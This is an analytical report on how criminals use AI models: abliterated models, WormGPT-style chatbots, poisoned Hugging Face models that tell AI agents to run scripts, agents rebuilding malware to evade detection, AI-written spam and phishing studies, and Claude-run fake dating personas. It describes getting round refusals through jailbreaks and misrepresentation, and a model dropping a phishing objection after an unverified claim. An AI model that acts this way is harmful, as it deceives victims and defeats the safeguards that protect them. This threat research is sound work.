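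Evidence about actual use is still anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions several people on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's program to a user who wanted a model's help with scam calls. It is unclear from these accounts whether any of the output reached a victim. The counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot test that found almost no safeguards on abliterated models, but the test does not show who uses them.

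### Chatbots that criminals sell to each other

Many criminals would rather pay for a chatbot than set up a model themselves. WormGPT, one of the first widely known chatbots for criminals, appeared in July 2023. Its creator advertised it on underground forums as an uncensored alternative to mainstream chatbots, charged tens to hundreds of euros a month, and claimed to have trained it on malware and other criminal material.

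WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, one of the base models in Lin and colleagues' top ten. If so, its creator had no refusals to remove. Researchers who tested WormGPT found it wrote fluent, persuasive emails for business email compromise. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the creator shut it down within months because of intense press coverage.

Since the original WormGPT shut down, sellers have offered several other chatbots under the same name, as well as rivals such as FraudGPT. Unit 42 examined one that it calls WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. When the researchers asked for ransomware, it gave them a simple working script and a ransom note. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. The developers of KawaiiGPT, a free competitor, claimed just over 500 registered users.

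Unit 42 calls such chatbots "a new baseline for digital risk" and says that attackers are using them. Its evidence is mainly advertisements, membership figures and its own tests. One Telegram channel had only 571 subscribers, some of whom are probably researchers or journalists. Unit 42 also describes much of the code it obtained as rudimentary and does not trace any of it to an attack.

Buyers often cannot tell which model they are getting. The makers of WormGPT 4 will not say which model it runs on. KawaiiGPT's creator claims to have built a custom model, but a progress report on the project's Telegram channel mentions development work involving the commercial models Grok and Claude.

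Earlier research suggested that most sellers do not have their own models. In a 2024 study of "Malla" (malicious applications of language models), Lin and other researchers examined 212 criminal services and identified eight underlying models. Some services used uncensored models, while others relied on jailbreaks. They offered phishing emails, fake websites and code for exploiting security flaws. The study describes the market when it was new, and the models the services used are now obsolete.

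The seller of Xanthorox, a more recent example, advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected its users' privacy and could write malware and ransomware by itself. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox actually combined open-source software with commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Buyers who had paid for privacy were therefore sending their requests to companies that could read them. Google closed the accounts it found.

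We can learn little about uncensored models from Xanthorox, because its seller relied on jailbreaking hosted models. Google's researchers concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on established ones. Open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3 could make them less dependent, because a seller could offer one that doesn't refuse requests, and no developer would be monitoring its use.

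Forum users do not seem fully convinced by the advertising. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts up to April 2026, found only a limited number of criminals using generative AI for social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or information). Forum members often ask each other for help with basic setup, and some advise others to rely on their own skills. Others worry that AI will put malware writers out of work, which suggests that they take it seriously. Sellers have noticed that the "AI" label helps sales. One advertised a new version of a long-established hacking tool whose main AI feature was a connection to Claude.

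Sophos did not test the products it describes. Forum posts are also a poor guide to actual use, because sellers exaggerate and criminals who find something that works have good reason to keep quiet.

### Uncensored models that infect their users

Some people who download uncensored models become victims themselves. On 26 November 2026, the researcher Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five rigged to attack their users. All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. One account had published two of them and another had published three (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

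Five models that had lost their refusals also contained instructions that an outsider had planted. Two of them contained a hidden program that could give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program could also steal passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. The other three models carried hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script.

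The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title refers to 2,428 downloads, and the number of infected computers is probably much lower. Loading a model did no harm by itself. For two of the models, the user also had to copy and run a command that the model displayed. The attacker did not add this command until 26 November, so people who had downloaded these models earlier received the hidden program without the prompt to start it. The other three models were dangerous only to people who had given an AI agent permission to run commands.

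Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one was still available that day on Ollama, another site that hosts models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

Attackers use ordinary models as bait too. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face that installed password-stealing malware (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The fake reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that somebody inflated the count to make the fake look trustworthy. If so, download counts on Hugging Face are easy to manipulate, which is another reason to be careful with the totals for uncensored models.

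## How much malware do models write, and how much of it reaches victims?

Nobody has a reliable count of how much malware generative models write. AI companies can see requests for malicious code, but they usually can't track the code after the conversation ends. Security companies detect malware arriving on their customers' computers but can rarely tell who or what wrote it. The published figures therefore measure different things and give very different impressions.

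### Written by a model, calling a model, or maintained by one

A criminal can ask a model to write malware and then use the finished program without the model. Unit 42 distinguishes this from malware that calls a language model while running, for example to get its next instructions. More recently, some attackers have delegated the maintenance of their malware to AI agents, models that can operate software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

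In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal in the United Kingdom who had built ransomware with Claude's help and was selling it on underground forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have written the harder parts alone. The seller was a customer using an uncompromised model in violation of Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic banned the account. It is unclear whether any buyer used the ransomware in an attack.

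PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025, calls a language model while it runs. A hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence used it, disguised as an image generator, against Ukraine. Once on a computer, it queried Qwen, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, for commands to gather information about the machine and copy documents. Google had not previously seen malware call a language model in a live operation.

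Google thought the group had probably stolen the access tokens that PROMPTSTEAL used. If so, this was compromised access, but the theft probably made little difference to the answers, because an intact model would normally help with routine jobs such as copying files and describing a computer's setup. Google also found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that security software would not recognise it. PROMPTFLUX was still in testing, and the version Google examined could not yet break into anything.

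The best-documented case of agents maintaining malware is a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product flagged something, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then placed the new version on a server, ready for use in live operations. The people in the group intervened mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions.

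Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets in the group's plans, scouting and live operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group did not necessarily get into all of them, but it stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It also stole the software development kit for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

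It is harder to say how much of this the malware achieved. The group got the mail by tricking people into granting access to their accounts, and reached the identity records with stolen login details. Neither theft seems to have depended on a program that agents had rebuilt. The malware had its own route to victims, through companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, but Anthropic does not give a number of devices infected that way.

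According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 misused an intact version of Claude. The model could still refuse requests, but it helped with everything from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and reports how many of them appeared on machines running security software from Unit 42's parent company.

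| | Guru and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Banned Claude accounts | Individual malware files |
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | December 2024 to June 2025, for data from customers' machines |
| Main result | 560 of 832 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware | 12 of 405 files (3%) appeared on customers' machines |
| Blind spot | What happened to the code afterwards | Machines that other companies protect, or that nobody does |

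Anthropic's and Unit 42's figures can both be correct. Many people could be making malware with AI, as Anthropic's figure might suggest, while very little of it reaches victims, as Unit 42's might.

The 67% describes well-documented offenders and doesn't measure how common they are among Claude's users. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they knew enough about what these users had done to classify it. Someone who asked for ransomware once and lost the account the same day would probably not have been included. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much malware they produced, since one person might produce fifty programs and another might never get anything to work.

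All of these users had access to a hosted model that still had its safeguards. Most were customers misusing it, though some may have been using other people's accounts. They used it mainly to prepare for attacks: nearly two thirds sought help disguising code or files, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise. The increase does not mean that attacks became more successful, because the score adds its three parts together,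 so a person who builds working malware can score highly even if there is no sign that anyone used it. The researchers chose this method to catch dangerous users early.

Over the same period, use of the model to build tools, including malware, fell by 12%, while requests for help with finding accounts on a network and extracting data from it became more common. If that trend continues, malware counts will become a worse measure of what attackers gain from AI. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that used Claude to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude to existing open-source security tools, so someone looking only for new malware could easily have missed what was new about the operation.

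### What the twelve files were

Unit 42's broad sample of 405 files included ransomware that used a language model and ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their names. Among the files that never reached a customer, the largest group was researchers' demonstrations, such as ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could have recovered the money. Others came from organisations testing their own defences, or were conventional malware that used an AI company's name.

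Eight of the twelve files that reached customers were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware family. (Unit 42's discussion mentions seven versions, but its list contains eight, which brings the total to twelve.) Several research groups believe that a language model wrote part of FunkSec. Unit 42 adds that FunkSec's developer produced seven versions in six days, and takes that pace as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence by itself, because a human programmer can easily build seven versions of a program in an afternoon. It is also unclear which model the developer used, so we don't know whether a compromised model was involved.

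The case for AI authorship is even weaker for the other four. The most widespread was a fake recipe application, which appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 treats it as an example of criminals exploiting the popularity of AI, which they could do without a model writing any of the code. Another file made the list because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. A third was an ordinary password stealer at the end of an infection chain in which AI reportedly played some part. The last was an installer posing as Dropbox. Unit 42 suggests that AI helps attackers write such installers quickly, but does not explain how it can tell that AI was used for this one. Unit 42 does not describe any of the twelve as calling a model while running.

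Only about 2% of the files were plausibly AI-written and also reached a protected machine. All of these belonged to one malware family, and Unit 42 reports that its parent company's products blocked every one.

The 3% figure is probably a poor guide to 2026, because the data from customers' machines end in June 2025, fourteen months before Unit 42 published. A program written in March 2026, for example, could not have appeared in those data and would have counted among the 97% that reached nobody. Unit 42 does not say how many of the 405 files are that recent.

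The method is also more likely to find malware that attackers reuse. Unit 42 searched its records for each file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file even slightly, so a new version built for a single victim would not match the copy in a public collection. Threat analysts told the news site CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). If they are right, searches for known files will miss more and more malware.

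The percentage also depends on how many demonstrations researchers upload, since each one lowers the share reaching customers without making anyone safer. The absolute number is more informative, but it covers only organisations that pay for one company's protection. Unit 42 cannot see infections among people with old computers and no security software, who are more likely to be infected.

Both studies also miss AI-written malware that carries no trace of AI. A criminal could run an uncensored model on a rented server, have it write a password stealer and send the program to a few hundred people. No AI company would see the request. A security company might well catch the program, but would probably record it as an ordinary password stealer. If malware writers use AI as readily as other programmers do, there could be a great deal of malware like this that is missing from every count of AI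 malware.

### Does it get past security software?

Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves. Ransomware has to lock the victim's files whether a person or a model wrote it, so security products that watch for suspicious behaviour can still catch it. None of the files in the study needed a new detection method. Unit 42 thinks malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to get their programs past good defences.

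Anthropic is more worried. Attackers used to have to spend time and money replacing malware once a security company learned to recognise it. GTG-20006 gave that work to AI agents. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, because capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their malware faster than defenders can learn to recognise it.

Anthropic and Unit 42 disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic's warning is mainly about defences that rely on a file's appearance, while Unit 42's confidence rests largely on other kinds of defence. Security software recognises malware partly by how the file looks and partly by what the program does when it runs. Rebuilding a program easily changes its appearance, but changing its behaviour is much harder, because a password stealer still has to collect passwords.

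There is still disagreement about what happens when agents can keep testing a program against security products until none of them detects it. If those tests include behavioural detection, the agents may find ways around that too. Neither Unit 42's data nor Anthropic's evidence can settle this. Unit 42's data end before the period that Anthropic's report covers. Anthropic's evidence shows that the agents aimed to produce undetected malware, but a program that passes an attacker's tests may still fail on a victim's network, where the defences may be set up differently and staff may be watching for anything unusual.

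Both companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, whose products did the blocking, and Anthropic benefits from being seen to catch sophisticated spies. Unit 42 is probably right about typical criminals attacking well-protected companies. Its conclusion is less certain for state-backed groups that can afford to run agents continuously, and for small organisations whose antivirus software mostly checks files against a list of known malware.

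### What attackers' own logs show

AI coding assistants keep records on the user's computer, and some attackers have accidentally exposed theirs online. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected these records and published an analysis in August 2026. The records give a more direct view than either count because they can show what an attacker asked for, how the model responded and sometimes what happened next.

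Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, sorts attackers' use of models into writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for security flaws. Most of the attackers used closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Safeguards did little to stop them. Attackers usually persuaded the models to help by misrepresenting what they were doing, without any sophisticated technique, so in most of these cases the model itself had not been compromised.

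There were exceptions. Some attackers appeared to be using accounts or keys stolen from companies to avoid paying for access. When a model refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. This is one of the few public cases where removing a model's refusals seems to have made a direct difference. Another attacker, who was building tools to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, met resistance from a model only after the tools were finished.

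Biasini found that experienced attackers got sophisticated results, while novices could produce malicious programs that worked but had limited functions, and then struggled to improve them. This fits Unit 42's point that writing malware and using it successfully are different problems.

One French-speaking attacker falls somewhere in between. The attacker, who seems to have been a fairly inexperienced programmer, used AI to turn published research on a well-known flaw in web software into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Some of the system's features did not work as advertised, but it collected data from 54 of the 9,180 systems on its target list, or about 0.6%. Automation makes a low success rate workable, and 54 victims is a serious result for someone with modest programming skills. The attacker's AI tool has not been named publicly, so it is unclear whether its model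 was intact.

A Turkish-speaking attacker reached more machines, but there is less evidence that AI was responsible. The attacker secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once, and payment records show that the scheme earned money. They constantly used AI to manage servers and fix faults, but the recovered conversations do not show a model creating or spreading the mining software.

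The models' work in the logs was also sometimes unreliable. In one case, involving bulk email rather than malware, a model was the main developer of a mailing system with tens of millions of records. It warned the operator that the plan looked close to phishing, then withdrew the objection after an unverified claim about where the addresses had come from. The system had persistent faults, and the model spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

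It is hard to generalise from these cases. Biasini calls the collection "significant" but doesn't give its size, and attackers who leave their records exposed on the internet are presumably more careless than average. More careful attackers might have less trouble with their software and be more likely to run a model on their own machines.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs a model through the stages of a break-in and was designed for people hired to test an organisation's security. Johnson reports that the effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers gaining control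 of systems.

The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Access through an illegal reseller is compromised access, but attackers who use open-weight models may not need to remove the models' refusals. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open-weight models are easy to overcome. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent given very basic instructions found and exploited a security flaw within 90 minutes.

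Better refusals would help only to a limited extent, because legitimate security testers make many of the same requests as criminals. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" for this reason, though he had hoped for more protection than he found.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but their activity is easy for defenders to spot. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which is close to Unit 42's position on malware.

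The size of the rise is unclear, since neither Johnson nor Martin reports a number of incidents. Incident reports probably also capture more of the agents' activity than of the AI-written malware, because an agent that tries every possible way into a network within minutes is easy to recognise as an agent, whereas malware written by a model may look like any other. A rise in these attacks does not necessarily mean a rise in malware, because an attacker who gets in through an old flaw or an exposed password may not need any.

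Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had been more cautious about what was already happening. Its annual review described a surge in the number of security flaws that software companies were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements may be compatible. Attackers could be exploiting old flaws more often while making little use of newly discovered ones, or the review may have gone to press before the autumn's incidents came in.

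The review also judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It expected defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control the systems under attack and can change them. But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC also cautioned in November that future frameworks might be designed to avoid detection. That would make the attacks harder to stop and count.

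## How much spam do models write, and does it work better than the human kind?

Spam is easier to measure than malware because email security companies keep large collections of it from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier evidence of how much spam models wrote was mostly anecdotal. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, analyzed a collection from Barracuda, one of these companies. They estimated that by April 2025, language models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages.

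### How to tell that a model wrote an email

The researchers had hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious or unsolicited between February 2022 and April 2025. They could not verify whether a person or a model had written the recent emails, but people had almost certainly written the ones that arrived before ChatGPT came out. They ran three AI-text detectors on these older emails and counted every email flagged as AI-written as an error, which gave them a false positive rate for each detector. They also tested the detectors on a varied set of emails that they had generated with language models.

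If a detector flagged 1% of the spam from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 40% of the spam from 2025, false alarms would explain only about one percentage point of the later figure. In the real data, all three detectors flagged a steadily growing share of mail after the release, especially among spam.

Hao and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it comes from the most precise of the three detectors, the one whose flags are most often correct. A detector that flags only clear cases will miss others, such as an email that a person drafted and a model lightly corrected, so the true share in this collection was probably higher.

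Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) extends the result to the average junk folder, but the emails in the collection all went to one company's customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, so it is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The estimate counts messages, not senders, so a few prolific spammers could account for much of it. The method also assumes that human spammers did not change their style on their own after 2022. They may have, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

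Barracuda attributes the lower figure for business email compromise to precise targeting, typically of one senior person. Someone who sends only a few carefully aimed emails saves little time by automating the writing. The detectors may also account for part of the gap, since many of these frauds open with only a line or two, which leaves less text to analyze.

### What spammers used the models for

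The machine-written emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical mistakes. Spammers also used models to produce several versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to marketers testing two versions of an advertisement to see which does better. But spammers might have wanted the variants only because filters recognise repeated text, so the variants alone don't prove that anyone was comparing results.

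The machine-written emails did not convey significantly more or less urgency than the human ones. In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao concludes that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had kept their old strategies. Asaf Cidon, a professor on the team, says this is not something to panic over "yet", because there are still effective ways to counter text-only emails.

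Barracuda thinks the better writing probably helps spam get past filters. That is plausible, but the collection is weak evidence for it because it consists of emails that Barracuda caught.

The study does not identify the models or how the senders got access to them. Model refusals would probably have made little difference to most of this work, since correcting the grammar of a sales pitch is a normal task, and even a fraudulent payment request can look like office correspondence.

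### Newer figures

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement since April 2025. In February 2026, Barracuda (2026) was still pointing to an *MIT Technology Review* article that used the April 2025 figure. The share of spam written by models is probably higher now because models have become much better, but this is a guess.

Security companies have published larger figures for phishing, which tricks people into opening harmful links or giving away information such as passwords. The academic survey *SoK* (2025) cites an estimate from KnowBe4, which sells security training, that 82% of phishing emails involve language models. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* covers a report by another company, Kaseya, that repeats an industry figure of 83%. The two figures are so close that they may be the same estimate.

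Another training company, Hoxhunt, puts the change much later. It says AI-generated phishing went "from a trickle to a flood" in December 2025, according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*. That is inconsistent with AI-generated messages making up 82% of phishing emails months earlier. The companies are presumably counting different things or looking at different mail, and none of their figures can be used to extend the Columbia series.

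### AkiraBot

AkiraBot is a program that posts advertisements through the contact forms and chat boxes on small businesses' websites. It promotes a service that promises to raise a site's Google ranking for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the service a scam. The security company SentinelOne obtained logs of the program's activity and several versions of the program, with files dating back to September 2024.

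The program collected some text from each site and sent it to an OpenAI model through the company's standard commercial API. The model returned a marketing message that briefly described the business, as if somebody had looked at the site. Each message was different, so filters could no longer catch them all by recognising one piece of text.

SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* reports that the program targeted more than 420,000 websites and spammed at least 80,000. The first number combines all the logs that SentinelOne found, while the second comes only from copies of the program dated January 2025, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a success rate. The January copies list about 11,000 failures, so the bot seems to have succeeded nearly nine times out of ten in that set. The total number of sites it spammed could be well above 80,000.

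A success here means that a website accepted the message. The logs don't show how many owners read it or paid for the service. Online reviews are weak evidence too, because SentinelOne suspects that the operator generated some of the many similar five-star reviews. Occasional one-star reviewers complain of spam or a scam.

Each request was for a marketing message about a real business, so an intact model's safeguards were unlikely to block it. OpenAI disabled the API key and told SentinelOne that using its models' output for spam is against its rules. But the rule concerns what happens to the message afterwards, which the model could not detect. An account-level check for unusual volume would have been more likely to catch the bot.

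Every version of AkiraBot used one of two API keys. Nobody has publicly established whether the operator stole the keys or opened the accounts normally, but the model would have written the same messages either way.

AkiraBot's operators started spamming without a model. SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023 that matched one of the program's fixed templates. The model made the messages more varied and relevant, while the operators worked hard separately on getting past the tests websites use to keep bots out. SentinelOne now considers the advertised web addresses the easiest thing to block, although the operators kept changing those too.

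### Do people click more often?

In the best-known experiment on this question, from December 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked on a link (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. The researchers recruited volunteers around universities, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails.

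The experiment randomly assigned volunteers to four groups of about 25. Only 12% clicked on an ordinary scam email, compared with 54% for both emails written by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person could step in to help the AI, the figure was 56%. In a similar experiment with 112 people a year earlier, at most 44% clicked on GPT-4's emails, while 79% clicked on the best human-written ones.

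With groups this small, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%, so the experiment can't show that the AI and the experts were equally good. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person based on what it found online. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

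The AI system mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both hosted models with their safeguards in place. The models never refused to research a target, and the researchers found it easy to get around refusals to write the emails. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), gives the same click rates, so the evidence is older than the 2026 date suggests.

KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports on a study that Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah publicised in September 2026. AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. But the work started around three years earlier and used GPT-4, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). The percentages match those in a pilot study by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored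 Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*.

In the pilot, 25 volunteers gave the researchers some personal information, which cybersecurity students used to write scam text messages, some by hand and some with GPT-4. The volunteers then ranked the messages by how convincing they were and said which ones they would click on. The 28% and 21% are therefore shares of messages that people *said* they would click on, knowing they were in a study.

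The difference is also too uncertain to support the headline. Francia and colleagues' interval for it runs from 2.9 points in favour of the human messages to 16.3 points in favour of GPT-4's. BYU also says that AI "matched or outperformed" humans in 80% of cases, but that figure includes ties. The more useful findings are probably that volunteers could identify the author only 52% of the time, close to chance, and that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as those from a generic organisation.

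*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. The researchers used open-weight models on their own machines to search public information about each target and write a suitable email, such as a conference invitation. For comparison, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

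| Study | Participants | What the researchers counted | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Clicks | 54% (56% with human help) | 54% by experts, 12% for ordinary scam mail |
| Francia and colleagues | 25 volunteers | Messages people said they would click on | 28.0% | 21.3% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 employees | Clicks | 10.0% personalised, 3.7% generic | 24.2% personalised, 4.1% generic |

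The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, which suggests that fluent writing alone adds little. Personalisation made a bigger difference, and the human's personalised emails were more than twice as successful as the models'. But the human was far slower, taking seven minutes per email, so writing to all 3,310 people in the models' group would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work. The models wrote to them for about three cents per email.

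Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by a model almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most people who got a generic one had none, and the two groups seem to differ in how readily they click. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with public information. Depending on how much information was available, 5.6% to 7.6% of them clicked on the model-written email and 3.3% to 6.1% on the human-written one. Compared with these rates, personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it, but the comparison groups were small, so the exact figure is uncertain.

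More information about a recipient did not always make the emails more effective. The people with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of personalised emails, about half the rate for everyone else in that group. The models included slightly less of a long profile in the email. People with a large public presence may also get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

The click rates are much lower than in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, probably partly because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, while Heiding's volunteers were expecting marketing emails. Another likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues did not try to find the best models or instructions, so they call their result a lower bound. An attacker with one of the leading models of late 2026 might come closer to the human expert's 24%.

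### From a click to a loss

None of these experiments measured theft. After clicking, a victim still has to type in a password, install something or send money, and the attacker may then have to get past a second login step or a bank's fraud checks. In the German experiment, a click led to a page about recognising phishing. The university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the 10% does not account for messages that a filter would normally stop.

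*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis concludes that organisations should measure leaked credentials and how often staff report an attack, as well as clicks. One employee's report can protect many others, so an email that gets more clicks could still do less damage if it also prompts someone to report it quickly.

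An experiment on romance scams came somewhat closer to measuring harm. In these scams, the criminal slowly builds a relationship by text before suggesting a fake investment. Researchers from four universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel compared a chatbot with human operators during the trust-building stage, according to WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). The bot got 46% of people to install an app, while the humans got 18% (Gaetano, *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, 2026).

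Installing an app at a chat partner's request takes more trust than clicking on a link, and in a real scam it could be the step before handing over money. The experiment ended before any investment, but it suggests that models may have a larger advantage in long conversations than in single emails, perhaps because a bot can reply attentively at any hour and doesn't get bored.

### "AI slop" in real campaigns

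Researchers who watch real criminals are often less impressed. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), a year-end review that the email security company published on 4 December, argues that AI has made email crime sloppier than the warnings suggested. Selena Larson, a Proofpoint researcher, had made a similar case at a conference in Dublin three weeks earlier, where she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense".

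Her main example from email is TA4903, Proofpoint's name for a group that specialises in phishing and business email compromise. The group used to send sophisticated emails impersonating US government bodies, but its emails have got worse since it began using AI, Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. The text often doesn't match the subject line or the attachment, and sometimes there is no text. The group also builds its fake websites with AI coding tools, and many of them look alike, which makes them easier to spot.

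The mistakes Larson describes are compatible with the finding by Hao and colleagues that machine-written emails have fewer grammatical errors. Those mistakes seem to come largely from criminals automating the process without checking the results. For example, a model can write a good paragraph about an invoice, and a badly built system can then attach it to an email about a parking fine.

Larson also argues that perfect grammar can make an email less believable, because real people make mistakes. That may be true of some messages, but she gives no click rates to support it, and BYU's volunteers could not tell which messages GPT-4 had written.

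Proofpoint's examples may also understate criminals' abilities. Analysts can easily recognise AI in an email with a blank body or a mismatched subject, but if a model writes a convincing email and the system sends it correctly, they may never find out that AI was involved. Worse emails could still be profitable if AI lets a group send many more of them, though Larson does not say whether TA4903 is making more or less money.

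Proofpoint has given a different impression elsewhere. In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) covered the company's warning that AI-written phishing can avoid the familiar warning signs, along with Proofpoint's own method of detecting such emails. Both claims could be true of different attackers. But a company that sells email protection has an obvious reason to emphasise the dangerous ones, so its researchers' scepticism deserves some extra weight.

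### The fake dating apps

The clearest public example of models deceiving people at scale comes from dating app chats rather than bulk email. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas running on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or up to about 94 per person.

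Users had a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. The studio therefore made money by keeping conversations going, and did not need to persuade anyone to make one large payment. It also paid real people for each message, video call or social media follow, so that suspicious users could see a live human. Even these workers chose between three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

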